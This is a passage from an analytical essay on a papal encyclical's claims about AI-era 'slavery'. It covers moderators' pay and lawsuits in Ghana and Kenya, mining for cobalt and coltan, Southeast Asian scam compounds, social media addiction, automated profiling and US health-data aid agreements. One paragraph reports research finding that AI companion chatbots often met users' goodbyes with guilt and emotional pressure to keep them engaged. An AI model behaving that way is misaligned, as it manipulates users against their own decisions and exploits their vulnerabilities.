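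A bigger problem is that Equidem interviewed only people it could reach who were willing to talk, and those with a grievance may well have been more willing. The interviews are good evidence that these abuses happen, but they don't reliably show how often. A larger survey helps a little. Fairwork, a research project at Oxford, surveyed more than 700 people on digital labour platforms and rated 15 platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Brookings reports that none scored above the "bare minimum".

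The Data Workers' Inquiry instead lets workers do the research. Milagros Miceli, who helps run it, explained the method in netzpolitik.org's *Data Workers Inquiry*. Each participant chooses the questions, interviews colleagues and decides how to present the results, while academics advise on method and legal risks. Miceli had interviewed about 100 data workers herself but thought insiders knew better what to ask. They probably do, but they also have a stake in the answers, so their reports are more useful for learning how a system of bonuses or bans works than for judging how typical it is.

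Workers in richer countries also face bad contracts. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who has studied click workers in 30 countries, says Europe's moderation firms resemble call centres, with intensive surveillance and a largely migrant workforce. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Content moderation*, he calls their contracts "really NDAs disguised as work contracts".

### A moderator's pay in Ghana

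The London-based Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ, 2025) reported that Meta's outsourced moderators in Ghana had a base wage of £65 a month. Teleperformance told TBIJ that it paid its Ghanaian moderators a base of more than double the minimum wage. Both statements can be true if the legal minimum was below £32.50 a month.

A living wage is a higher standard than the legal minimum. It lets a full-time worker give a family decent food, housing, transport and schooling, with a little left for emergencies. At little more than twice the legal minimum, £65 seems unlikely to cover all this in a Ghanaian city. One moderator in Ghana told Equidem that his base salary wasn't enough to live on.

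His bonus made up 72 per cent of his income. If his base pay was also £65, he earned about £232 in total, including a £167 bonus. That total is more than seven times the minimum wage, which explains why people want these jobs. But a month of missed targets would have cut his income by almost three quarters. Moderators elsewhere doubt that they can control whether they earn their bonuses. One in Colombia told UNI that managers demanded more speed, changed the quality standard every month and "always take away our bonuses". Equidem proposes that bonuses should make up no more than a quarter of pay, which would raise the guaranteed part of the same £232 from £65 to at least £174.

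Leila Janah, the late founder of the contractor Sama, defended paying by local standards, saying that much higher wages would "distort local labor markets". Her claim is debatable. It might justify paying a moderator in Nairobi less than one in California, but it doesn't justify putting most of the wage at risk. Lawyers who visited the Ghanaian moderators told TBIJ that they hadn't seen worse conditions in six years of working with moderators around the world.

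### The Kenyan lawsuits

Data workers have taken their complaints furthest in Kenya, which was already well known for data work by 2023. *In Nairobi’s Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (Hellerstein, 2023) profiles a former university science teacher who joined Sama when it was doing most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. The workers' lawsuits began a year before the article and still haven't settled the main questions.

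Daniel Motaung came to Nairobi from South Africa in 2019 to work for Sama. According to his court filings, Sama's advertisements used terms such as "call centre agents" and didn't warn applicants about disturbing material. Doctors later diagnosed him with post-traumatic stress disorder and severe depression. He tried to organise a union, and Sama dismissed him, saying he had bullied and coerced colleagues. In May 2022 he sued Sama and Meta, alleging forced labour, human trafficking and breaches of his constitutional rights, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)*. Sama denied the allegations. Meta argued that it had never employed him and that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it.

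Motaung's lawyers replied that Sama was Meta's agent. Sama's staff used Facebook's internal systems, and Meta's software tracked their screen time and movement during working hours. Kenyan judges have been fairly receptive to this kind of argument. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya called Facebook the "true employer" of its Kenyan moderators, according to *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023) by Foxglove, a British legal campaign group that supports the workers. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that moderators could sue Meta in Kenya.

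That appeal also covered a second case, in which about 185 moderators from several African countries challenged their mass dismissal. They alleged that Meta and Sama had started the redundancies in retaliation for a petition about working conditions, and sought $1.6 billion. Meta and the moderators agreed to mediation in August 2023, but the dispute continued, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya content moderators filed a lawsuit against Meta alleging poor working conditions*. The labour court postponed its rulings in both cases, which it had planned for 12 February 2026, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026).

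On 27 April, allAfrica reported that the court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama in a case over "alleged labour rights violations". A ruling on labour rights is different from a finding of trafficking or forced labour.

Thirty former moderators have since demanded 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, over trauma and exploitation, according to Muthoni in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*. Last month the Oversight Lab, a group that campaigns for accountability in Africa's technology sector, called for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group objects that workers end up pursuing a contractor while the company that benefits from their work stays at a distance, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*.

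### Specialists and machines

Leo's description of poor young people on minimal wages leaves out the specialists who also do data work. As chatbots have improved, a casual rater can no longer tell whether an answer about tax law or kidney disease is right, so AI companies also pay lawyers, doctors and programmers to write hard questions and correct the replies. These specialists often work from home in rich countries, at professional rates. AI companies don't publish how much they spend on them compared with people like the Ghanaian moderator, so outsiders can't tell how quickly the balance is changing.

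Models also do part of the work. One model can grade another's answers against written rules, which reduces the need for human raters. TikTok told TBIJ that automated systems now take down 80 per cent of the material that breaks its rules, and the company has put moderators' jobs at risk in Britain and elsewhere. Casilli still expects AI companies to need human-checked data for as long as models learn this way.

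UNI argues that automation adds to the burden on the remaining moderators, because they still have to identify the most disturbing content, often while software monitors their speed. If machines handle the easy cases, disturbing content could make up a larger share of each moderator's work even as the number of moderators falls. For the 1,108 people who lost their jobs at Sama, the immediate problem is unemployment.

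### Which minerals, and how much of them for AI

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, including neodymium, that manufacturers use mostly in magnets for motors, fans and hard drives. Most come from large mines in China, where machines crush the ore. Some come from northern Myanmar, where workers wash the metals out of hillsides with chemicals and outsiders can hardly check conditions. Children breaking and sorting ore by hand are seen much more often at small cobalt mines in the south-east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. Leo seems to be using "rare earth elements" as newspapers often do, to mean any metal that electronics makers compete for.

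The Vatican has known about the cobalt mines for years. Good Shepherd sisters founded a mission in the mining city of Kolwezi in 2013 at the local bishop's invitation. Catherine Mutindi, one of the sisters, presented the mission's work in November 2021 at the Vatican department where Czerny was then an under-secretary (Mutindi, 2021, in *Eradicating Child Labour, Building a Better Future*).

Léocadie Lushombo, a Congolese theologian who teaches in California, spoke beside Czerny when the pope presented the encyclical in May. She likewise extends the discussion from rare earths to cobalt. According to Santa Clara University's *Jesuit School of Theology’s Léocadie Lushombo tapped for Pope Leo XIV’s encyclical*, she spent 12 years doing practical work for aid organisations. In her written commentary, Lushombo (2026) quotes Leo's sentence about crushing and a Congolese miner who told the writer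 Siddharth Kara, "We work on our graves." Miners like him earn less than $2 a day, she writes. She connects this labour to AI through graphics processing units, the chips used to train and run AI models.

The connection between AI and cobalt mining is weaker than she implies. Congo produces over 70 per cent of the world's cobalt, according to Techpoint Africa's *The AI empire is built on exploitation*, but most cobalt goes into rechargeable batteries, mainly for electric cars, phones and laptops. Chips contain only traces of it. Data centres run on mains electricity, and many of their backup batteries contain no cobalt. There seems to be no reliable figure for AI's share of cobalt demand, but it must be small.

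The case for assigning AI part of the blame is stronger for coltan. This ore yields tantalum, which is used in small components that keep the voltage steady on circuit boards in AI servers, phones and other electronics. Much of Congo's coltan comes from the eastern provinces, where armed groups are strongest. Tricontinental (2024), a left-wing research institute that campaigns on the subject, asserts that militias in Congo force people to work in mines for little or no pay. This is best treated as an allegation about some sites, since many people also dig coltan for traders without armed coercion.

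Families in eastern India and southern Madagascar collect mica by hand, often with their children. The mineral splits into thin sheets and is used to insulate electrical parts. Paint and cosmetics makers buy it as well as electronics firms, so here too the AI industry is one of many buyers.

### Applying the legal questions

None of the reported cases of data work amounts to slavery in the legal sense. The moderators most commonly fear losing their jobs, and when Sama dismissed Motaung, he was free to go home and sue.

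Whether the work was forced labour is harder to decide. If Motaung proves that the advertisements deceived him, he has a good argument that he never offered the work freely, because applying for a call-centre job is not agreeing to watch killings. He would still need to show what penalty kept him there once he knew what the job involved. For foreign moderators, the penalty would most likely concern their immigration status. A Kenyan television report on the mass dismissal said that migrants who lost their jobs would have to leave the country. If a manager used this to keep someone working, the case would resemble that of the British care worker whose sponsor threatened to cancel a visa.

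Withholding a labeller's earned wages to make her stay would also be forced labour, while never paying her would be theft. Denying her a bonus because she missed a target may be neither, even if the target was unfair. The Ghanaian moderator's pay therefore looks exploitative without being forced labour, unless his managers also invented reasons to withhold the bonus and stop him leaving. Unpaid overtime under threat of dismissal is the hardest to classify, because almost any employee can lose a job for refusing an order. It comes closest to forced labour when the worker would also lose a permit or months of back pay.

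Motaung's trafficking claim depends on the same evidence. His recruitment from South Africa through a misleading advertisement would not be enough to prove trafficking, because under international law a stressful, badly paid job isn't exploitation unless it amounts to forced labour or something worse. Kenyan law may define exploitation more broadly, which is one reason the outcome matters beyond this case.

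Anti-Slavery International studied delivery and ride-hailing work in *Platform economy* and found conditions that suggested a risk of forced labour, but it admitted that involuntariness and coercion were hard to determine in platform work. Equidem's *Realising Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 200 delivery riders and data workers, reports "widespread forced labour risks". These risks are a reason to investigate, but they don't establish how many people are in forced labour.

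Some data workers call their own work slavery. Joan Kinyua, the founding president of Kenya's Data Labelers Association, and her colleague Michael Geoffrey Asia did so in BehanBox's April 2026 interview, *Data Work Under Big Tech Is A Form Of Modern Slavery*. Kinyua had started annotation work with high hopes but found pay that didn't justify the work, no social security, burnout and trauma. She and Asia also see an imperial pattern in who does the labour and who gets the credit. In an interview with the AI Now Institute, Kinyua objected that even the phrase "human capital" hides the people whose labour built AI. These are strong complaints about exploitation and recognition, but they don't describe a person who can't leave, and a court would deal with most of them under employment and safety law.

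Conditions vary more among miners than among data workers, and they include the only cases here that could be slavery in the strict sense. If armed men keep people at a coltan pit, make them dig and shoot those who run, that is forced labour. If the men also hold them indefinitely and dispose of them as they like, it is slavery. Tricontinental's allegation, where true, describes forced labour and could include slavery.

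Most small-scale miners aren't in that position. Agnès Kabwiz leads a cooperative of them in Lualaba, the cobalt province. In SouthWorld's *Agnès Kabwiz. "We continue to advocate for human rights"*, she describes a life of pain that many women in mining share, as well as "resilience, empowerment and our fight for survival". A woman who digs because her family has no other income is under terrible pressure, but nobody is threatening to penalise her for stopping. If she were working off a loan from the trader who buys her ore, she could be in debt bondage.

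Consent makes less difference for the children. A 1999 international convention bans hazardous work for everyone under 18, even if they agree to it and nobody forces them. A boy who crushes cobalt ore beside his mother is doing illegal child labour. If his parents hand him over to a pit boss to be exploited, that is a practice similar to slavery, and if the boss recruited him for that purpose, it is also trafficking. Leo's sentence about scarred and injured bodies fits all of these children, so readers can't tell from it which of them are enslaved.

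### Lushombo's "structural sin"

In an interview about Leo XIV's encyclical, Lushombo told Vatican News that she visits Congo twice a year and sees young people growing more dependent on technology companies, along with environmental damage and exploited labour. "This is structural sin," she said. Catholic theologians use the phrase for wrongs that institutions and habits keep going, so that people contribute to them without intending harm. The term suits the many cases in which people suffer serious harm but no single person owns or threatens them. For example, a moderator could fall ill after a Meta executive seeks cheaper moderation, a contractor bids low to win the work and a supervisor cuts a break short, even though each of the three could defend what they did.

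The idea explains why Leo could group such different people together. One weakness is that if a whole system is guilty, nobody in particular has to pay compensation or go to prison, and Motaung's lawyers have spent four years trying to overcome that kind of answer. Lushombo seems aware of this, since she also criticises the companies' lack of accountability and wants local communities to help find solutions. She doesn't read the encyclical as hostile to AI.

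She also doesn't think the problem begins with AI. In her commentary, she extends the same concern to immigrant farmworkers, whose work feeds other people. In *What Does ChatGPT Have to Do With Slavery?* (McKeown, 2026), she called Leo's attention to digital workers "prophetic" and urged people to "care about knowing" how their use of AI affects others. That advice is sensible for data work, because a company's customers can ask who rated its answers and on what terms. It is less useful to someone worried about Congolese cobalt, because most of the cobalt a person uses is in their phone and car, which they would still have if they gave up chatbots.

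## Human trafficking through digital platforms

The last people on Leo XIV's list in paragraph 173 are victims of trafficking, which comes closer than anything else on the list to slavery in the legal sense. Leo writes that criminal networks use online platforms, messaging systems, anonymous payments and profiling to recruit, control and transport victims, who are "very often minors". He says the networks treat people as "data" to track and "packages" to move. He gives no example, but the best-documented one is the scam compounds of Southeast Asia, guarded sites where gangs hold people lured with false job offers and force them to defraud strangers online.

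### From a job offer to a ransom

The fullest recent account, *A Wicked Problem* (2026) from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws on interviews with 19 survivors and testimony from about 45 more. One interviewee, a Sri Lankan with a degree in human resources, had lost his job as a travel agent in the pandemic and was living on odd jobs in construction when he accepted the job offer that took him to a compound. A Sri Lankan survivor, probably the same man, had to send videos of himself speaking English and typing. Tests like these make a false job look real. Other survivors went through several interviews or watched films of a pleasant office and contented staff.

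Survivors most often said they met recruiters on Facebook. The recruiters then moved the conversation to an app such as Telegram or WhatsApp. They often arranged the flights and pressed people to leave within days on tourist visas. Once inside, most survivors had their passports taken, often on the pretext of arranging a visa, and found that only the operators could leave through the gates.

Platforms played a smaller part in persuading people than Leo's writing might suggest. OHCHR's percentages correspond to seven survivors who were recruited by someone they knew and trusted, seven who first heard of the job from such a person, and only five who found it on social media by themselves. One Indian man was recruited by a friend from his village, who video-called to show him the office.

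The debts grew inside the compounds. Survivors typically saw a written contract only after they arrived. One Bangladeshi had to sign up for 18 months, promise to make the operators $200,000 and "agree" to heavy punishments. A Thai survivor's target was $9,500 a day, more than 20 times the Bangladeshi's daily average, so it may have been meant for a whole team or may have been impossible to meet. Managers deducted money for minor rule violations and added missed quotas to workers' debts. None of the 19 received the full salary the recruiter had promised.

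The Sri Lankan was among those who described working more than 16 hours a day. Managers kept people awake with coffee and very cold rooms, and had low performers tortured in front of the others at morning assemblies. The operators demanded at least $3,000 from him for his recruitment and living costs before he could leave. Other victims' families received ransom demands of up to $100,000, and some traffickers made relatives watch the torture on a video call. Thai officials later recognised the Sri Lankan as a trafficking victim, which freed him from immigration penalties, but he told his family only that he had lost his passport in Bangkok.

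### Counting the captives

The usual figure for the scam compounds is 300,000 people, but nobody has counted them. OHCHR took its "at least 300,000" from other bodies' estimates, including work published in 2024 by the United States Institute of Peace, a research body funded by Congress. The figure covers the whole scam workforce, including some people who went willingly. In July the UN's migration agency, the IOM, issued an alert about the compounds. The Straits Times' *UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centres is surging* (2026) puts the workforce in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos at "as many as 300,000", so OHCHR's minimum was being reported as a maximum within five months.

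*UN says human trafficking into Asian scam centers is surging* (Farge, 2026) reported that the IOM had warned of a dramatic increase in forced scamming, with victims from more than 80 countries. The workforce figure of 300,000 can't confirm that increase, and older estimates don't help much. In 2023, OHCHR cited at least 120,000 people forced to scam in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia, according to UN Geneva's *Hundreds of thousands trafficked into online criminality in southeast Asia*. Those estimates covered only captives in two countries, so subtracting them from 300,000 would not give a growth rate.

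INTERPOL, the international police organisation, had identified victims from 66 countries by March 2025. It also reported that 74 per cent of victims had gone to Southeast Asia (INTERPOL, 2025). This figure comes from five years of INTERPOL notices, mostly requests to find and arrest suspects, so it covers only cases that police forces chose to circulate. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) then misreported the figure as 74 per cent of all compounds, and UN News (2026) repeated the mistake.

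The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) counts only the victims whom national authorities detect. Its latest global report, published on 30 November 2026, uses official statistics from 152 countries, according to the press release reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN report* (2026). Forced criminality, in which traffickers make victims commit crimes of any kind, accounted for 8 per cent of detected victims in 2024. DevelopmentAid's *UNODC human trafficking report* gives the same share for 2022, up from 1 per cent in 2016. The total number of detected victims also held steady between 2022 and 2024.

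In July, the UN Secretary-General called forced online scamming the fastest-growing form of trafficking (UN Ukraine, *On World Day Against Trafficking in Persons*, 2026). He may be right, but detection figures up to 2024 don't show it, and they could easily miss it because officials recognise so few of these victims. Between September 2022 and December 2024, authorities removed 6,364 people from one economic zone in Laos and formally recognised 25 of them as trafficked.

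Evidence that the business has spread to other regions is firmer. INTERPOL's *Crime Trend Update* (2025) lists new centres in the Middle East, Central America and West Africa, which could become a second hub. In Namibia in early 2024, police broke up a centre where a gang had forced 88 young people to commit financial fraud. Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026) adds Latin America and South Asia, citing UNODC's new report. Police have stepped up their operations. *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), a bulletin from the UN crime research institute UNICRI, lists 651 arrests in an African operation against online scams and 201 in a cybercrime operation in the Middle East and North Africa. These arrests may not all involve forced labour.

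### What AI adds

The scam compounds are older than the AI boom. INTERPOL has traced cases of forced online fraud back to 2015, and it first alerted its member countries to the problem in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT came out. Gangs built the business with fake profiles, stolen photographs, written scripts, messaging apps and cryptocurrency.

AI makes several of these steps easier. A recruiter can now produce a convincing job advertisement in almost any major language without a fluent speaker. Scammers can support a false identity with deepfakes, which are synthetic images, voices or video of a real or invented person. OHCHR cites evidence that criminals also use AI to search social media for people who show signs of money trouble or distress over work. This is close to the profiling that Leo describes.

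In 2024 UNODC judged that gangs in the region still preferred human models for live video because real-time deepfakes weren't good enough. The software has improved a great deal since then.

Machine translation may also have changed whom the gangs recruit. UN Women's *Joint statement on the World Day against Trafficking in Persons* (2026), issued in July with other UN agencies, described the victims as often educated, multilingual and digitally skilled. OHCHR found a wider mix, and one expert told its researchers about survivors who "don't even know how to use a phone". Gangs may have less need for graduates if software writes the English, but this is only a guess, and 11 of the 19 survivors had degrees.

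### Would automation free the captives?

A chatbot can now keep up a long, friendly conversation in dozens of languages, which is much of what captives do all day. A gang may pay a recruiter up to $7,000 for another captive, whom it then has to house, feed and guard. Software costs less and doesn't have to be guarded, so automation may reduce the forced labour over some years.

Even if AI takes over the typing, gangs can still profit from captives by extorting ransoms from their families, moving stolen funds through their bank accounts, forcing some of them into prostitution and selling them to other compounds. AI could also let each captive handle many more targets, and businesses often want more workers when each one becomes more profitable. Capable chatbots were already widely available when the IOM issued its July warning, so there is no sign yet that they have reduced trafficking, although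 the data are too poor to rule it out. Over the next few years, each scam will probably need fewer typists, without a clear fall in the number of captives.

### Girls and online recruitment

Leo's phrase "very often minors" fits sexual exploitation much better than it fits the compounds, where most people are in their twenties and thirties, although recruiters have also targeted children as young as 14. Girls rose from 23 to 33 per cent of all detected victims of trafficking for sexual exploitation between 2019 and 2024, according to The Straits Times' *Traffickers increasingly target girls online, UN report finds* (2026). The number of girls detected rose by 78 per cent over the same period. Fabrizio Sarrica, a UNODC researcher, said traffickers who work online target girls in particular.

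UNODC treats social media and messaging apps as an important cause of the rise, alongside economic pressure on families and weaker social ties. The figures include girls whom traffickers recruited offline, and better police work would also raise the count. They leave out children whom abusers coerce into sending sexual images, unless someone records the case as trafficking. The total number of minors sexually exploited online must therefore be considerably higher than these figures.

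### Slavery in the legal sense

Compound operators buy and sell people. OHCHR concluded that many victims lived in slavery or servitude, most starkly where operators traded them between compounds, sometimes through online marketplaces. It cites Amnesty International's interviews with 58 survivors, 32 of whom said that operators had sold them into a compound, that they had seen others sold, or that managers had threatened to sell them.

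Selling a person is one of an owner's powers, and the operators here also have the kind of possession that the Research Network's guidelines require. Guards and locked gates keep people in, and the operators hold their passports. Some operators refused to release workers who had completed their contracts, so the captives couldn't foresee an end to their captivity. Many captives also meet the tests for debt bondage and forced labour. Leo's word "packages" is almost literal, since UNODC found in a few investigations that recruiters collect between $500 and $7,000 for each person they deliver.

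Some people knew they would be running scams and went because they needed the money. Under the Palermo Protocol, a victim's consent doesn't count once traffickers have used force, fraud or abuse of vulnerability. Someone who agreed to cheat strangers hasn't agreed to captivity and beatings. But workers who can take their pay and leave when they like are committing fraud without being enslaved, so it would be wrong to call all 300,000 people slaves.

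### When police arrest the victims

People who leave the compounds often go straight into a police cell or immigration detention. According to Bastión's *Trata de personas* (2026), an article on a Uruguayan site, the preface to UNODC's new report describes them as victims whom authorities largely treat as criminals. Bastión also points out that when police book a captive for fraud, the case is counted in the fraud figures rather than the trafficking figures.

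Under the non-punishment principle in international guidance, states shouldn't prosecute trafficked people for crimes they committed as a direct result of being trafficked. Southeast Asian governments have accepted this principle in a treaty, and regional guidelines of June 2025 apply it even to serious crimes such as scamming. But states don't always follow it. Charities in Thailand helped 34 survivors whom police had arrested after their release, and some of them spent years in detention. A court in Chiang Rai cleared eight of the 34 in July 2025.

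Some workers are hard to classify as victims or offenders. Managers ordered the Bangladeshi with the $200,000 contract to beat other workers, and filmed him for a recruitment video that later persuaded other Bangladeshis to come. Another survivor was told he could leave only if he found two people to replace him. Courts have to decide how much choice such people had, and police also meet willing scammers who claim to have been captives. Meanwhile, people who lost savings to the scams want somebody punished. Individual screening is the only fair way to separate victims from offenders, and the finding of only 25 victims among 6,364 people suggests that officials in Laos did very little of it.

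Few of the people at the top have faced trial. OHCHR cites US findings from 2025 that authorities in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar hadn't arrested or prosecuted compound owners or operators, although Cambodia has since arrested and deported one prominent businessman, Chen Zhi. Survivors have occasionally won in court. One man released from a Myanmar compound in February 2025 sued the agency that had promised him a customer service job in Thailand, and won in Kenya's labour court.

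### Using AI to find traffickers

Platforms and banks can use similar technology against the gangs. Software trained on past examples, called a classifier, can score job advertisements for warning signs such as an inflated salary or one phone number on dozens of posts. Banks can look for suspicious payment patterns. OHCHR recommends that platforms verify job postings and flag suspicious recruitment. In July 2025 TikTok's Philippine arm agreed with the country's migrant workers department to get better at finding and removing scam accounts.

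Civil society groups complained to OHCHR that platforms had taken down accounts that warned people about the compounds, while traffickers went on recruiting. The groups blamed poor moderation and badly tuned algorithms. A Bangladeshi survivor reported the Facebook group where he had met his recruiter, but recruiters kept using it. These complaints don't show how often platforms make such errors.

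Even an accurate classifier would raise many false alarms, because most job advertisements are honest. Suppose a platform carries a million of them and 1,000 lead to compounds. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest would flag 900 dangerous advertisements and 9,990 honest ones. About eleven in every twelve flagged advertisements would be harmless, and 100 dangerous ones would stay up. Moderators would then have to check nearly 11,000 posts, many in languages that few of them read.

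Experts told OHCHR that recruiters have adapted by promising lower, more believable salaries, which removes one of the warning signs. Platforms also can't detect offers made on end-to-end encrypted apps or in person by a friend in the village. Banks' checks can hurt victims, since a bank may permanently bar a customer whose account carried stolen money, even if a gang forced her to open it.

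## Dependence, surveillance and the taking of data

*Magnifica Humanitas* also deals with people who, unlike captives in a scam compound, are not locked up: users who can't put down an app (paragraph 170), applicants whom software profiles and ranks (171), and poor regions whose health data outsiders collect (178). One tradition in political philosophy explains all unfreedom by starting from the slave's condition, so the word "slavery" may be more relevant to these cases than the legal definitions suggest.

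### Services built to hold attention

Leo XIV writes that companies often design platforms to capture people's time and attention, "exploiting their vulnerabilities and weakening their inner freedom". He seems to use "inner freedom" to mean the ability to act on one's own considered decisions, such as logging off at ten o'clock. A platform that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer. Its software records what holds each user's attention and supplies more of it, the endless feed removes natural stopping points, and notifications bring people back. Designers also test different versions and keep those that lengthen visits, so a company can exploit a weakness that none of its staff set out to find.

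On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google to pay $6 million to a woman who had sued them over social media addiction (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Meta replied that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (Michigan Public, *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial*, 2026). Both companies had appealed by mid-July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). TikTok, YouTube, Meta and finally Snap settled a second case, brought by two teenagers, on confidential terms before a verdict (Bansal, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*, 2026). The companies evidently don't trust juries, but the settlements don't show how many young people the apps have harmed.

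Researchers disagree about that, partly because they measure different things. Many study "problematic use", meaning compulsive and excessive use that causes significant distress or disrupts daily life. It affected 7 per cent of adolescents in 44 countries in 2018 and 11 per cent in 2022, according to *Digital media balance and mental health*. *Problematic gaming, problematic social media use, and psychological well-being in adolescents* reports that it affects 14 per cent of girls and 8 per cent of boys at age 15. Neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists social media addiction as a disorder, and *Loneliness and Problematic Social Media Use Among Adolescents* notes that researchers have no agreed definition.

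Lien and Feng (2026), in *Social Media Use and Mental Health in Adolescents and Young Adults*, combined 59 studies covering 547,697 people. Psychological distress had a correlation of 0.39 with problematic use but only 0.15 with time spent. Squaring these correlations shows that distress shared about 15 per cent of its variation with problematic use and about 2 per cent with time spent. The first figure is higher partly because the definition of problematic use includes distress. Sceptics can also point to *Connected but at Risk*, which cites analyses of several large datasets in which digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in adolescents' well-being.

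Correlations also don't show whether phone use makes teenagers unhappy or results from their unhappiness. Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, came closer to an answer by surveying 1,195 young people in Melbourne every year and adjusting for their earlier mental health. Among those who used social media for more than two hours a day, an extra 6.3 in every 100 (margin of error 2.7 to 9.9) had high depressive symptoms a year later, compared with those who used it for less than an hour. For girls aged 12 and 13, the difference was 10.8 in every 100, with a very wide margin of error. The study found no clear pattern for self-harm. Participants estimated their own hours of use.

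In a school year of 200 pupils, a difference of 6.3 per 100 would mean about 13 more with high symptoms, if social media is the cause. Yet if there were as many heavy users as light users, the difference between them would explain only about half a per cent of the variation in who has such symptoms. So the sceptics and the Melbourne team are closer on the numbers than they sound, and much of their disagreement is about whether an effect of this size matters. Thirteen pupils seems a lot, given that a company could redesign the product.

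None of these studies measures inner freedom directly, and a boy can be cheerful yet fail every time he tries to stop. They do suggest that losing control matters more than hours of use. *Everyday Digital Technology Use and Youth Health*, a review of studies that followed young people over time, found no consistent link between intensive use and poor mental health. That fits Leo's emphasis, though the survey figures indicate that the problem he describes affects roughly one adolescent in ten.

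AI companions, chatbots that play a friend or partner, may make it harder for people to stop using them. In a 2025 survey by the American group Common Sense Media, 72 per cent of US teenagers had tried one and about half used one regularly. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 occasions when users of such apps said goodbye. In more than a third, the app replied with emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint at something the user would miss. In experiments with adults, these replies increased activity in the app after the goodbye by up to 14 times. This is good evidence that such replies can keep people in a conversation they had decided to leave, but there is still little long-term evidence on how companions affect teenagers.

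### Scores and rankings

Paragraph 171 concerns the power to "profile, predict and influence behavior" that comes from collecting data on people's movements, purchases and relationships. A bank's software might compare a loan applicant with thousands of earlier borrowers and estimate her chance of defaulting. If the estimate is above a set level, the bank turns her down. She sees only the refusal and can't tell whether the software used an old address or marked her down for living in a poor district.

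A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. Leo similarly says in paragraph 164 that such decisions must be "understandable, contestable and subject to oversight".

Companies often answer that a person makes the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington tested that safeguard in 2025 by having 528 people choose job candidates with simulated AI recommendations. Without AI, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. When the advice was severely biased, they followed it about 90 per cent of the time. No real jobs were at stake, and trained recruiters might resist biased advice more, or less if they were more rushed.

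Leo also writes of an "architecture of visibility", in which platforms shape opinions and encourage conformity by amplifying some things and hiding others. The measured effects on opinion are modest. In an experiment on the platform X, which *Science* published in November 2025, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues reordered the feeds of 1,256 Americans for ten days, showing some people more hostile political posts and others fewer. Feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. A shift that small is hardly control over anyone's conscience, but a platform can reorder the feeds of hundreds of millions of people at once. Self-censorship is harder to measure because it consists of posts that people never write.

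### Health data in exchange for aid

In paragraph 178 Leo calls health records, epidemiological profiles and genetic maps the new "rare earths" of power. Whoever controls such data for a whole people can train predictive models, guide investment and decide who gets medicines first. He adds that outsiders often collect it "under the pretext of aid, research or innovation". He doesn't name a country or company, but in the months before he signed the encyclical, the United States began to demand health data as a condition of aid to African governments.

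Cullinan (2026) reports in *Controversy, Secrecy And Suffering After Year One* that 35 countries had signed health agreements under this policy by September 2026. Lerner and Barry-Jester (2026) report in *Digital Colonialism* that Uganda will give the US direct access to nine health data systems for seven years, including the one that manages individual patients' records. In return, Uganda gets $1.7 billion over five years, less than the US used to provide.

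The terms of the agreements vary. Human Rights Watch's *Human Rights Assessment of the 2025-2026 US Bilateral Health Agreements* (2026) examined seven of them. Six commit the government to negotiating broad data-sharing arrangements later. Five cover samples and genetic sequences of new pathogens, and a country that withholds these could lose its funding. A leaked draft template would let the US pass the samples to up to ten American organisations outside government. If one of them develops a vaccine, the US promises to "prioritize" the supplying country's requests, but only after American needs are met and if funds are available. Uganda's agreement puts all data activities under Ugandan privacy law, while Kenya's gives that protection only to information shared for audits.

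Ghana, Zimbabwe and Namibia refused the terms of American aid, mainly because of the data. You, Gao and Xu (2026) write in *World Insights* that Washington wanted 25 years of Ghanaian health records under a five-year agreement. They work for Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which has an interest in making American aid look bad. But they quote the head of Ghana's Data Protection Commission, who called the terms "outsourcing the health data architecture of the country to a foreign body".

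American officials say they need the data to protect people from disease and that it will be aggregated and anonymised. In Kenya last month, the US envoy Carla Benini repeated that the data would be anonymised, according to The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026). A Kenyan court had suspended that country's agreement in December 2025. The Court of Appeal has since let it go ahead while the privacy case continues, because patients who need treatment for HIV, tuberculosis or malaria could die if it were halted, as allAfrica reported in October.

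Even perfect anonymity would answer only part of Leo's complaint. It would keep a neighbour or employer from learning a patient's HIV status. But Leo is mainly worried about what someone can do with the records of an entire people, and a forecast of Uganda's demand for HIV drugs is just as useful without the names. However, these reports don't show that anyone has misused the data or trained an AI model on it. Outbreak data also has public value, and donors have good reason to check what their money buys. The critics' strongest objection is to the one-sided terms.

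### "Data colonialism"

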